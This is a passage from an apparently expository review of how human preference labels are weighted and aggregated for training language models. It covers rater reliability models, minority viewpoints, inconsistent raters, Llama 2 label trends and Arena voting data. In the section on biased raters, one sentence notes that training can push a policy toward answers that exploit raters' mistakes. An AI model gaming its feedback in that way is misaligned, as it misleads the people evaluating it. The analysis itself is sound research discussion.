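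2. Each rater's reliability score q is the average of the diagonal of her confusion matrix, which is her estimated accuracy averaged over the three possible truths.
3. RGPO leaves out the tie votes and gives each remaining vote a share proportional to its rater's q. If H is the entropy of the split in bits (0 for a unanimous vote, 1 for an even one), the consensus is s = 1 − H. The pair's DPO loss is then multiplied by ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), with λ normally set to 1.

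This multiplier has a fairly mild effect. It is 0.50 for an even split, 0.59 when four equally reliable raters split three to one, and 0.88 for a unanimous vote, so an evenly split pair still counts 57% as much as a unanimous one.

The consensus step also departs from the log-odds rule, because it gives each rater a share of the vote proportional to q. Ana would have 43% of the vote against Ben and Cleo's combined 57%, so the multiplier would be barely above its minimum, even though Ana has an 80% chance of being right. The shares within a pair always add up to one, so two raters who click at random and happen to agree produce the maximum multiplier.

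The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the helpfulness labels of MultiPref, which has 227 raters, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2. They compared the results with training on labels from an equal-weight vote. They used DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO. SimPO drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over an answer's length, and IPO aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected answers. Two benchmarks measured how often the trained model's answers beat those of an older GPT-4 model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions and reports both a raw and a length-adjusted win rate, and Arena-Hard has 500 difficult queries.

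With Llama and DPO on MultiPref, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%. The researchers repeated this run, leaving out each part of the method in turn. They also tried ordinary DPO after removing labels that raters had marked as guesses or as not confident.

| Training on MultiPref, Llama with DPO | AlpacaEval 2, raw | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight labels | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
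| Full RGPO | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |
| RGPO without loss scaling | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| RGPO without Dawid-Skene labels | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Equal-weight labels, unsure votes removed | 38.7% | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Most of the gain came from the Dawid-Skene labels. Scaling the loss helped a little on top of them, but on its own it lowered two of the three scores. Setting the scale λ to 3 narrows the multiplier to between 0.50 and 0.66, which is close to no scaling, yet it gave the best AlpacaEval 2 results of the six values tried (41.9% raw and 39.1% length-adjusted). At 2.5, the length-adjusted rate was only 36.4%. Such jumps between neighbouring settings suggest that part of the variation is noise. The listed training settings include only one random seed, so the size of that noise is unknown.

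The Dawid-Skene step changes which pairs enter training as well as their labels. RGPO labels 29.0% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12.3% for the equal-weight vote. On HelpSteer2, the shares are 31.9% and 11.7%. Both methods drop ties before training, which leaves RGPO with 7,424 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,177. The paper credits RGPO with more efficient training, but the time per pass through the data fell by about 19%, as did the number of pairs.

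Some of the improvement may therefore come from leaving out close pairs, regardless of how reliable the raters are. The experiment with unsure votes doesn't settle this, since it removed only about 4% of individual labels. A closer comparison would drop the same number of pairs, choosing those on which the raters were most divided, without estimating anyone's reliability.

Across both datasets, both models and all three training methods, 32 of 36 scores rose and four fell. All four falls were with Qwen:

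- on MultiPref, Arena-Hard fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with DPO and from 81.3% to 80.9% with IPO
- on HelpSteer2, the raw AlpacaEval 2 rate fell from 40.3% to 39.8% with DPO and from 40.6% to 40.0% with IPO

The paper marks 15 of the gains as statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. Some of the largest gains only partly reversed losses caused by preference training. Llama's Arena-Hard score was 36.9% before any preference training. SimPO on HelpSteer2 cut it to 6.1%, and adding RGPO raised it to 26.1%, which is still lower than the score without preference training.

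Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge, so the results don't show that people would prefer the new answers. The length-adjusted rate corrects for such judges' known bias toward longer answers, but not for other biases, such as favoring a confident tone. The researchers also didn't check RGPO's labels against gold items, which would have directly tested whether the weighted labels are right more often.

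The reliability scores also have problems. On MultiPref they averaged 0.646, and most lay between 0.5 and 0.8. The researchers traced the scores below 0.4 mainly to raters who had labelled very few pairs, so these scores may be poor measures of how well those raters judge. A prior would have pulled them toward the average. The researchers also claim that the scores account for the difficulty of each rater's pairs, but the Dawid-Skene model has no term for difficulty.

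On HelpSteer2, where six label positions stand in for raters, the scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699. But the later positions exist only for pairs that received more labels, so differences between pairs could explain this spread as much as differences between raters. Of the two datasets, only MultiPref can be used to test whether weighting actual raters helps, and there the clearest gains outside SimPO were about two to three percentage points, with a single model.

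## When disagreement is not error

The case for weighting raters by reliability has three premises: each comparison has one right answer, raters report that answer with some noise, and the raters who agree most with the others report it most accurately. RGPO, for instance, relies on all three. Whether the first and third hold depends on what the raters are judging.

A user asks how many days February had in 1900, and one answer says 28 while the other says 29. The right answer is 28 even if every rater picks 29, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Agreement among raters can still mislead if most of them make the same mistake, such as forgetting the rule about century years.

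A user asks for a birthday poem for his sister, and a rater compares a sentimental poem with a dry, funny one. If she prefers the dry one, she hasn't made an identifiable mistake. The developer can still define the right answer as the one most people prefer, but then a rater's "accuracy" measures how common her taste is.

A third user asks whether to tell his dying mother that his brother is in prison. One answer advises him to tell her, and the other advises him not to. Philosophers disagree about whether such questions have right answers. Even if this one does, a developer can't write a gold item for it without taking a side. Treating agreement among raters as a sign of accuracy therefore means assuming that the majority is right about morality.

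For cases like the last two, *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) recommends the word "variation", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all hold. Many real comparisons mix the types. For example, an answer about divorce may contain a legal error and have a tone some readers like, and two raters could differ over either.

### How a consistent minority loses its weight

Suppose eight of ten raters like full explanations and two like terse answers. The two groups prefer the same answer on some pairs and opposite answers on the rest. Every rater is equally careful and reports her own preference 90% of the time. A Dawid-Skene model fitted to many of these labels will nearly always treat the majority preference as the correct label. The eight raters will have an estimated accuracy of 90% and a log-odds weight of 2.20. The other two raters' estimated accuracy depends on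 how often the groups differ.

| Pairs on which the groups differ | Estimated accuracy of a minority rater | Log-odds weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 30% | −0.85 |

If the groups prefer different answers on half the pairs, a careful minority rater gets zero weight, the same as someone who flips a coin. Her votes are then also ignored on the other half, where both groups prefer the same answer and she picks it 90% of the time. If the groups differ on three quarters of the pairs, the model counts her vote in favour of the answer she rejected, as if she had mixed up the buttons.

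In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) found a similar effect in simulations with an 80/20 split. Majority vote, the Dawid-Skene model and three related methods all stayed accurate about what the larger group thought, but they recovered the smaller group's labels less often as the share of divisive items rose.

### Labels with no preference behind them

The minority rater in this example has a real preference. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many labels don't reflect one. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that many people's answers to policy questions barely correlated with the answers they gave months later. It distinguishes four kinds of response.

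| Kind of response | What the rater does | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no view but answers anyway | Answers change when the item returns | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Answers change with the wording | Ask the question more carefully |
| Measurement artifact | Misreads the task or the criterion | Illogical scores, or groups that read the criterion differently | Fix the task or screen raters |
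| Genuine preference | Reports a real attitude | Answers hold up across time and wording | Use for training |

To help distinguish rater error from real disagreement, a developer can check a rater's consistency by repeating an item later, rewording it, reversing the order of the responses, or comparing the rater's judgments on different items about the same value. These checks don't detect a stable difference in interpretation. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can pass every check.

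The 44 repeated PRISM ratings mentioned in the first section come from this paper. The researchers classified 25 of them as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers also report that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this is partly true by construction, since they used content type to classify the cases.

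To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated how harmful the same 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100. The raters judged users' requests, so their ratings aren't preference labels, but the dataset is unusually good for studying disagreement because every rater judged every prompt.

Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. However, the average rating for that pair also fell, from 79.6 to 64.7, so raters as a group may have seen a real difference between the requests. A pair about reverse-engineering software is stronger evidence of inconsistency, because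 22.2% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart even though the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3.

### Did filtering remove noise or a point of view?

According to the paper's main text, filtering out highly inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. The main text also reports a 13.19-point difference in mean harm ratings. The appendix reports a smaller effect from filtering.

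The researchers split the raters at the median of an inconsistency score, then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if at least three rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half, rather than from everyone, flipped 17 of the 150 labels, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The two counts add up to 28, which is probably where the 18.6% comes from. The paper doesn't say how many raters the filter removed, but a median split drops about half, or roughly 50 people. The 13.19 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

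The inconsistency score doesn't come from repeated items. It compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary in general:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of her ratings drawn at random

A rater with stable judgements can have a ratio near 1, which the researchers interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Suppose two raters score eight privacy prompts, ranging from mild to severe, and two harmless prompts on other subjects. A strict rater gives 90 to all eight privacy prompts and 10 to the harmless ones, so her ratio for privacy is 0. A permissive rater gives 90 to the four most severe prompts and 10 to the other six, so his ratio is about 1.07. Each would give the same scores again tomorrow. They differ only in how severe a privacy prompt must be to get a high score,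 but a filter based on this ratio would remove the permissive rater and keep the strict one.

This could explain why raters with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues see the correlation as evidence that inconsistency isn't symmetric noise, but noise could also produce it. If careful raters averaged 63 and careless ones placed the slider at random, the careless ones would average 50, 13 points lower, without sharing any point of view.

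Other results don't settle the question. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, which counts against the idea that the filter silenced a particular demographic group, but people with a permissive standard needn't share an age or a political party. The ratio varied much more between themes than between people. Stable differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the variance the traits didn't explain, so one score per person is a poor summary.

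The flips show that the choice of raters affects the labels, especially in a dataset whose designers deliberately included many borderline prompts. They don't show which labels are better. Removing a random half of the raters would show how many flips come merely from changing the sample of raters, and a retest would show whether the permissive raters give the same scores again. The study leaves open whether filtering improves a reward model.

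### Separating inconsistency from difference

A retest distinguishes a careless rater from one with unusual tastes. In the earlier table of raters, a careful rater from either group repeats her choice 82% of the time, and a coin-flipper 50%. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. With 20 repeats, chance moves a match rate of 82% by about nine points either way. Twenty repeats are therefore usually enough to identify a coin-flipper but too few to rank careful raters.

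Asking raters to explain their labels can help separate mistakes from differences of interpretation. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), the source of the sentence data that Chew and colleagues analysed, four people labelled 500 items and explained their labels. Two months later they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A rater who rejected her own earlier explanation had probably made a mistake. If she still accepted it but others didn't, they more likely interpreted the item differently. *VariErr NLI* found that errors were often mixed in with legitimate variation, so keeping every minority label would also keep many mistakes.

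Chew and colleagues propose a statistical test for this kind of data. They model the chance that one person accepts another's label, with separate terms for the item, the person who gave the label, the person judging it, and the pairing of those two people. If most of the variation comes from items, some questions are simply hard, and it is reasonable to assume that each item has one correct label. If certain people consistently accept each other's labels and reject everyone else's, the raters probably have different standards.

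The way a developer asks for a judgement also matters. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge the same answers twice, once by scoring each answer and once by choosing between two. With ties allowed, a student's choice matched the preference implied by her own scores only 60% of the time. Two students making direct choices agreed 59% of the time. Students mostly disagreed about different pairs in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. Ordinary inconsistency could also explain much of this, and repeating the task in the same format would show how much.

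### Testing for a single consensus

Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in anthropology in 1986, estimates a group's shared answers and each person's knowledge of them at the same time, much as the Dawid-Skene model does. Unlike that model, it first tests whether the group shares one set of answers.

The analysis starts from a table of correlations between every two people's responses. It breaks the table down into separate patterns of agreement, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much of the table it accounts for. A person's competence is her share in the strongest pattern, and competence then serves as her weight:

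consensus answer = sum of (competence × response) / sum of competences

A common rule is to accept a single consensus if the first eigenvalue is at least three times the second. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* (2026) applies this rule to food preferences.

This rule can miss a small minority. In the ten-rater example, suppose the groups differ on half the pairs. Two raters from the same group then have a correlation of 0.64, and two from different groups have a correlation of 0. The first eigenvalue is 5.48 and the second is 1.64, so the ratio is 3.3 and the ratings pass the test for a single consensus. The two minority raters get a competence of zero. With a split of seven to three instead of eight to two, the ratio falls to 2.1 and the ratings correctly fail the test. A developer should therefore also check which raters have low competence and whether they agree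 with one another.

The word "competence" can mislead. In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied the theory to survey answers from ten countries and from language models. The models scored higher than people on some topics, but the researchers warn that this reflects closeness to the majority pattern rather than better cultural knowledge. Analysts still sometimes use the scores to exclude people. *Comprehending Adverbs of Doubt and Certainty in Health Communication* describes dropping participants who depart too far from the consensus, but recommends checking for subgroups first.

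Later versions of the theory estimate several consensuses at once. Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI*, used a model that infers the number of groups from the data. Among 2,105 American adults who answered 62 questions about AI, it found four groups, with 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 members. One group was more positive than the others throughout, and another was more negative. Such a uniform shift can be hard to distinguish from the differences in scale use that PEBS corrects.

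### Fitting several groups or a distribution

If raters do fall into groups, a model can estimate a right answer for each group. In NUTMEG, rater j gives her own group's answer with probability θ_j and otherwise answers from habit, regardless of the item. For the careful minority rater in the example, θ would be 0.8, which is her edge over guessing when she is judged by her own group's standard. It would stay at 0.8 however often the two groups differed, so her weight would reflect how carefully she rates rather than what she prefers.

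In the simulations by Ivey and colleagues, NUTMEG's estimates of rater competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one correct answer per item. NUTMEG also recovered most of the minority group's answers. However, the simulated raters followed NUTMEG's assumptions, and the researchers gave it each rater's group. With five labels per item and a 20% minority, about a third of items have no minority label, so NUTMEG has to estimate the group's answer from other items.

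Real groups are harder to identify. In PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in harm ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits. Most of the variance was between prompts, which limits how much any trait could explain, but grouping people by age or politics would still miss many of their differences. Li, Mire and colleagues found that adapting safety models to individual raters improved predictions of their ratings, but this takes many ratings per person. NUTMEG applies the first premise within each group, so someone with unusual tastes for her group still looks careless.

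Another option is to predict the distribution of preferences, such as 80% of people preferring answer A. This doesn't require sorting raters into groups, and it preserves the minority preference. But an 80/20 split can mean that a fifth of people always prefer B, or that everyone picks A four times out of five. Having each rater label the same comparison twice would distinguish these cases, because raters would repeat their choice every time in the first case and 68% of the time in the second. Without repeated labels, the predicted distribution includes careless labels as if they were real preferences.

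Pooled labels also hide how strongly people feel. Suppose seven of ten raters mildly prefer A, each picking it 75% of the time, and the other three strongly prefer B, each picking it 99% of the time. A wins 52.8% of the pooled comparisons, so a standard reward model scores A 0.11 higher. Yet if we average the ten raters' score differences, B is ahead by 0.61. Ten identical raters who barely preferred A would produce the same pooled result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that with as few as two raters whose preferences differ, no algorithm can always recover their average reward from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Rater identifiers make it possible to estimate each person's scores, but averaging them assumes that different people's scores are on a comparable scale.

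### Where a single label makes sense

Reliability weights still make sense for questions like the one about February 1900, because a rater who picks 29 doesn't represent a point of view that the policy should reflect. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines from disagreement that arises when raters have to draw on their own beliefs. Developers can usually resolve the first kind by correcting mistakes or improving the task. The paper recommends recording and studying the second.

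A written safety rule can turn a contested question into one with a right answer. People may disagree about how harmful a request about reactor controls is, but if the rule forbids helping anyone disable a reactor's safety systems, they can check whether an answer gives that help. A rater who overlooks a clear violation has made an error, whatever her values are. Developers can measure her reliability with gold items labeled by the people who wrote the rule. People may still disagree about what the rule should say, and raters will disagree again if it depends on a word like "harmful" without defining it.

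Developers may also choose to follow the stricter raters on dangerous requests because a missed danger does more harm than an unnecessary refusal. Calling the extra weight a reliability weight would hide that this is a decision about risk, which doesn't require strict raters to be more accurate.

For matters of taste, a policy that knows nothing about the user still has to give some answer, and a majority vote is one way to choose it. Weighting raters by agreement increases the majority's advantage. In the ten-rater example, the minority has 20% of the votes but no weight if the two groups differ on half the pairs. A developer who only wants to discount careless raters can base the weights on repeated items instead. All ten careful raters would then count equally, although repeated items don't reveal a habit of judging by length.

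## How closer answers change a rater's accuracy

For comparisons that have a right answer, a developer can weight raters by how often they find it. A rater's accuracy depends on the pairs she judges, so the single figures in earlier examples, such as 90% for Ana and 60% for Ben, apply only to a particular set of pairs. Training keeps changing the policy, which changes the pairs that raters see. If the two answers in a typical pair become closer in quality, every unbiased rater's accuracy falls, and a bias that hardly mattered on the old pairs can decide most choices on the new ones.

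### Raters without bias

In the choice model, an unbiased rater's accuracy is σ(β_j·g), where g is the size of the quality gap, so her log-odds weight is β_j·g. When two raters judge the same pair, the ratio of their weights is

(β_1·g) / (β_2·g) = β_1 / β_2

so it doesn't depend on the gap.

For example, three unbiased raters with reliabilities of 3, 1 and 1 are right 95%, 73% and 73% of the time when the gap between the answers is 1, and their weights are 3, 1 and 1. At a gap of 0.2, they are right 65%, 55% and 55% of the time, and their weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The best rater outweighs the other two combined in both cases, so the weighted vote always follows her, but with less confidence at the smaller gap. If she prefers A and the others prefer B, A has a 73% chance of being better at the larger gap and a 55% chance at the smaller one.

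Close pairs also need many more labels. A majority of seven unbiased raters with a reliability of 1 is right 91% of the time at a gap of 1. At a gap of 0.2, reaching the same accuracy takes about 180 raters, because dividing a small gap by five multiplies the number of votes needed by about 25.

The constant ratio holds for pairs with the same gap, but developers usually know only a rater's average accuracy over pairs with many different gaps. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 2 and half have a gap of 0.5. Raters with reliabilities of 3 and 1 are then right 91% and 75% of the time, and weights calculated from those averages have a ratio of 2.1. If every gap shrinks to a quarter of its size, the averages fall to 71% and 58%, and the ratio rises to 2.8. The better rater should now count for relatively more because the easy pairs, on which she could do little better than the other rater,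 are gone.

The ratio moves the other way if raters differ in how often they slip rather than in how fine a difference they can see. In the Crowd-BT model, the ratio between the weights of raters with η values of 0.95 and 0.75 falls from 2.5 at a gap of 4 to 1.8 at a gap of 0.25. So even if the raters are unbiased, a developer who wants to adjust weights for closer answers needs to know why the raters make mistakes.

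### When one rater has a bias

Eva has a reliability of 3 and a bias of 2.5 toward the longer answer. Her bias is the same however much longer that answer is, which is roughly how the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* behaved. Finn has a reliability of 1 and no bias. The longer answer is better in half of the pairs. Eva is right with probability σ(3g + 2.5) when the longer answer is better and σ(3g − 2.5) when the shorter one is.

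| Quality gap | Eva, longer answer better | Eva, shorter answer better | Eva, average | Finn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 97% | 99% | 88% |
| 1 | 100% | 62% | 81% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 27% | 63% | 62% |
| 0.2 | 96% | 13% | 54% | 55% |

Eva is eight percentage points more accurate than Finn when the quality gap between the answers is 1, but Finn is slightly more accurate when the gap is 0.2. Eva's bias toward longer answers stays at 2.5, while the effect of quality on her choice, 3g, shrinks with the gap g. Below a gap of 0.83, the bias is stronger, so she usually picks the worse answer when it is longer.

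If the shorter answer is better in every pair, Eva's accuracy at a gap of 0.2 is 13%. Her correct weight is then −1.9, so her vote for A is evidence that B is better. Such pairs become more common if training pushes the policy toward answers that exploit raters' mistakes (see the next section).

When length favours either answer equally often, the reversal is too small to matter. Eva and Finn differ by 0.6 percentage points at a gap of 0.2, and a developer would need about 50,000 gold items per rater to detect that difference. The larger change is the loss of Eva's lead, which means a developer gains nothing by giving her extra weight.

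Eva's votes are still useful to a developer who knows which answer is longer. At a gap of 0.2, her vote multiplies the odds in favour of the answer she picks by 3 if it is the shorter one, but by only 1.1 if it is the longer one. Finn's vote always multiplies the odds in favour of his pick by 1.2. The best rule is to follow Eva when she picks the shorter answer and Finn otherwise, which is right 57% of the time.

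All these figures come from the choice model and the numbers in the example, not from measurements of real raters. They also assume that Eva's bias stays at full strength as the quality gap shrinks. If her bias instead grew with the number of extra words, and the length difference also shrank to a fifth, she would be right 64% of the time at a gap of 0.2 and would keep her lead over Finn. The reversal therefore requires answers to become similar in quality faster than in surface features such as length.

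### Better answers are not always closer answers

A policy can improve without its answers becoming closer in quality. Suppose a policy answers a maths question correctly 20% of the time, and a rater compares two independent attempts. Exactly one attempt is correct in 32% of pairs. That share rises to 50% when the policy is right half the time, then falls to 9.5% when it is right 95% of the time. For questions like this, raters get more clear-cut pairs in the middle of training than at the start.

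A policy's average quality is also a weak predictor of the quality of any one answer. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, had a language model score the accuracy of 256,634 answers from Arena, the public site where visitors compare two anonymous models. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variance in scores, and the rest was among answers from the same model. Much of that remaining variance must come from differences between prompts, so it doesn't measure how far apart two answers to the same prompt are.

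In the same data, 40% of answers got a perfect score for accuracy. When both answers in a pair are fully accurate, raters have to choose based on other things, such as completeness, clarity and style. Some of these are part of quality, but raters' biases also influence these choices more than when one answer is plainly wrong.

### The Llama 2 preference data

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) records how preference labels changed as Meta's chat model improved. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Raters wrote a prompt, chose between two answers, and marked the chosen one as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". During the collection, Meta trained new versions of the model and used the latest ones to generate answers for the next batches.

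The share of pairs that raters marked as negligibly better or unsure rose sharply over the batches, while the share marked significantly better fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the models improving, which meant raters had to choose between two equally good answers.

That explanation is plausible, but several other things changed at the same time:

- Meta asked raters to start with simple prompts and move to more complex ones. A reward model's scores for the answers fell over the batches, which the researchers take as a sign that the prompts had become harder.
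- The average answer grew from 159 to 259 tokens, and the average example, including the earlier conversation, from 547 to 1,008. Raters had more to read and more chances to miss something.
- The weekly number of comparisons rose 45-fold, from 5,561 to 249,356. Meta hired more raters as it went, so newcomers probably gave many of the later labels.
- The raters who stayed became more practised. Practice could help them notice small differences, or it could make them readier to admit that they saw none.

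The chart of all labels can't separate these causes. Meta could have separated them by mixing a random sample of pairs from the first week into the pairs that raters labeled in the last week. If the same raters had marked a smaller share of the old pairs than of the new ones as unsure, newcomers and practice could not explain the difference. Matching the prompts would then have controlled for their difficulty.

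In the same data, a helpfulness reward model trained with the standard loss matched the rater's choice less often when the rater found the two answers closer. It matched on 79.1% of test pairs marked "significantly better", 66.9% of those marked "better", 59.8% of those marked "slightly better" and 54.5% of those marked "negligibly better / unsure". Agreement fell even more steeply for Meta's separate safety model on safety pairs, from 94.3% to 55.3%.

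These percentages measure agreement between a reward model and a rater, so either one's mistakes can lower them. If the two err independently, the 54.5% agreement on the least clear helpfulness pairs could come from a perfect model and a rater who is right 54.5% of the time, or from a perfect rater and a model that is right 54.5% of the time. It could also come from a model and a rater who are each right 65% of the time, since they would be both right or both wrong on 0.65² + 0.35² = 54.5% of pairs. The labels on these pairs are hard to predict, but we can't tell how many of them are wrong.

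The grouping also relies on the raters' own judgment of how far apart the answers were. A rater who overlooks a serious factual error may call a pair close when the true gap is large. The fall from 79.1% to 54.5% is therefore evidence that the strength of preference raters report is related to how predictable their choices are. It is weaker evidence about how accuracy changes with the true quality gap.

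### Agreement on close pairs

Comparing different kinds of pairs within one project avoids some of the problems of comparing one week with another. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, reports that its researchers agreed with one another on about 80% of comparisons between a summary from an early model and one written by a person, and on about 65% of comparisons between two summaries from a single policy trained with reinforcement learning. If the researchers were equally accurate and erred independently, these rates imply accuracies of 89% and 77%. The lower figure is more relevant to preference training, which often compares two answers from the same policy.

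When the researchers discussed comparisons together, their agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the original disagreement may have come from one person missing details, although people can also persuade each other to make the same mistake.

Touvron and colleagues found a similar pattern when three raters compared Llama 2 models with competitors. They measured agreement with Gwet's AC2, which corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lower when the two models had similar win rates. This suggests that the answers in those comparisons were harder to separate, although similar win rates don't guarantee close answers, since two models can each win half the prompts by a wide margin.

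Physicians also disagree most about borderline answers. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 pass-or-fail judgements by 186 physicians on whether an answer to a health question met a given criterion. These judgements grade single answers, so they are not preference labels. Physicians disagreed on 38.5% of cases with a pass rate below one half, but on 1.9% of those with a pass rate above 94%. This pattern arises partly because the same grades define both the pass rate and the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas left out the grade they were trying to explain, the effect remained but was much weaker.

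Their data also suggest that a single score per physician would have been little use. Removing the votes of seven unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians' general strictness explained 2.4% of the variance in grades, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. That remainder includes real differences in quality between answers, as well as individual physicians' reactions to particular cases and momentary lapses, so not all of it is disagreement.

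The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a prompt left out necessary context or used ambiguous wording. Raters disagreed no more on questions that medicine has not settled than on others. A developer might therefore recover some agreement on close pairs by giving raters the missing information, without changing the raters or their weights.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model judges also match human ratings less well when answers are similar in quality. The researchers suggest that these models mostly learn from pairs with a clearer difference. But the test measured agreement by correlation, so some of the drop would appear with any judge. Selecting pairs that people rated as similar removes most of the variation in the human scores, which lowers the correlation.

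Even so, overall agreement between raters has not visibly declined. It was 72% among the paid raters in the 2020 summarisation study and 71.4% among the experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues in 2026. *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on professional work, found 71% agreement among experts who spent over an hour on each comparison. Models improved greatly between the first and last of these studies, but the tasks also became harder and the raters more expert. These changes may have offset one another, so the similar percentages don't show that closer answers have no effect on agreement.

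### Ties and near-copies on Arena

Arena lets voters declare a tie, so it provides more recent data. Fradkin and colleagues used votes from the summers of 2024 and 2025, of which 17% were ties and 15% rejected both answers as bad. In an earlier, partly overlapping set from May 2023 to August 2024, the shares were 18.7% and 17.0%. Ties have not become more common on the site even though the models have become much better, but the two sets aren't strictly comparable because Fradkin and colleagues kept only English conversations. Arena also usually pairs two different models, while preference training often pairs two answers from the same policy.

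Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for pairs on Arena that come closer to that situation. Using 1.8 million votes, they compared unrelated models with different versions of the same model, such as two releases a few months apart. Voters chose neither answer in 44% of comparisons between versions and in 35% of comparisons between unrelated models. (These shares appear to include votes that both answers were bad, since plain ties make up under a fifth of the votes.)

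When voters did choose between two versions, however, they were more decisive than the Bradley-Terry model predicted. Bakshi and colleagues fitted a multiplier k to the score difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k·(s_A − s_B))

The value of k is fixed at 1 for unrelated models and estimated at 1.37 for versions of the same model. The better version wins 76% of the time when the Bradley-Terry model predicts 70%.

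One explanation is that near-copies share most of their features, so a voter only has to judge the few details that differ. Answers from unrelated models differ in many details of content, tone and layout, and the voter's reactions to these add noise. In the choice model, a rater's reliability would then rise as answers become more alike. Halving the gap from 1 to 0.5 would lower the accuracy of an unbiased rater who starts with a reliability of 1 from 73% to 66%, rather than to the 62% expected if reliability stayed constant. If reliability rises by the same factor for every rater, the ratio of their weights still doesn't change.

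The size of this effect is uncertain. Dropping ties may remove the voters who saw no difference and leave those who saw a clear one. When Bakshi and colleagues kept all ties in the model, k fell to 1.21. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, k was 1.23, with an interval from 0.97 to 2.37. The votes are also consistent with different voters caring about different features that related models share, which could produce the same pattern without anyone judging more precisely.

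There is even less evidence on pairs of answers from the same policy. In the comparisons from the 2020 summarisation study, Bakshi and colleagues estimated k at 1.17 for such pairs, but the effect didn't appear in the training portion of the data on its own. They consider the question unresolved for reward models. Raters without a tie option must also choose on pairs that Arena voters would have called ties, so their accuracy on close pairs could be lower than Arena votes suggest.

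### Following the same raters

Testing whether the ranking of raters by accuracy changes requires measuring each rater's accuracy on answers from successive policies. No published study appears to have done all of this, but several have done part of it.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models that didn't change over time. For a given pair, the share of ties stayed flat. When voters picked a winner, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and this share didn't change during 2024. (It had fallen in 2023, when there were few votes.) Arena voters therefore didn't become more hesitant over time, which makes it a little more plausible that changes in the answers, rather than the passage of time, caused the growing uncertainty in the Llama 2 labels. Meta's paid raters may have behaved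 differently, though. Arena voters did become more willing to reject both answers, a change in standards that the next section discusses.

In the 2020 summarisation study, most batches included pairs of one summary from the same early model and one written by a person. The researchers tracked how often raters preferred each kind, and the share stayed roughly constant while the policies improved. This is evidence against a large shift in taste, but these were the easiest pairs in the project. In the example, Eva is right 99% of the time at a gap of 2, so a check on easy pairs would not reveal how badly she does on close ones. The study's check also covered the rater pool as a whole, while some raters left and others joined.

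In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chat model, received people's votes on it, and then trained it further for a second round of votes. After adjustment for style, eight of the ten models moved closer to a reference model in the second round. The estimated effect of answer length on votes rose from 0.17 to 0.39 between rounds, but the uncertainty intervals overlap. The analysis pooled the voters, so even a real rise could have come from different people voting in the second round.

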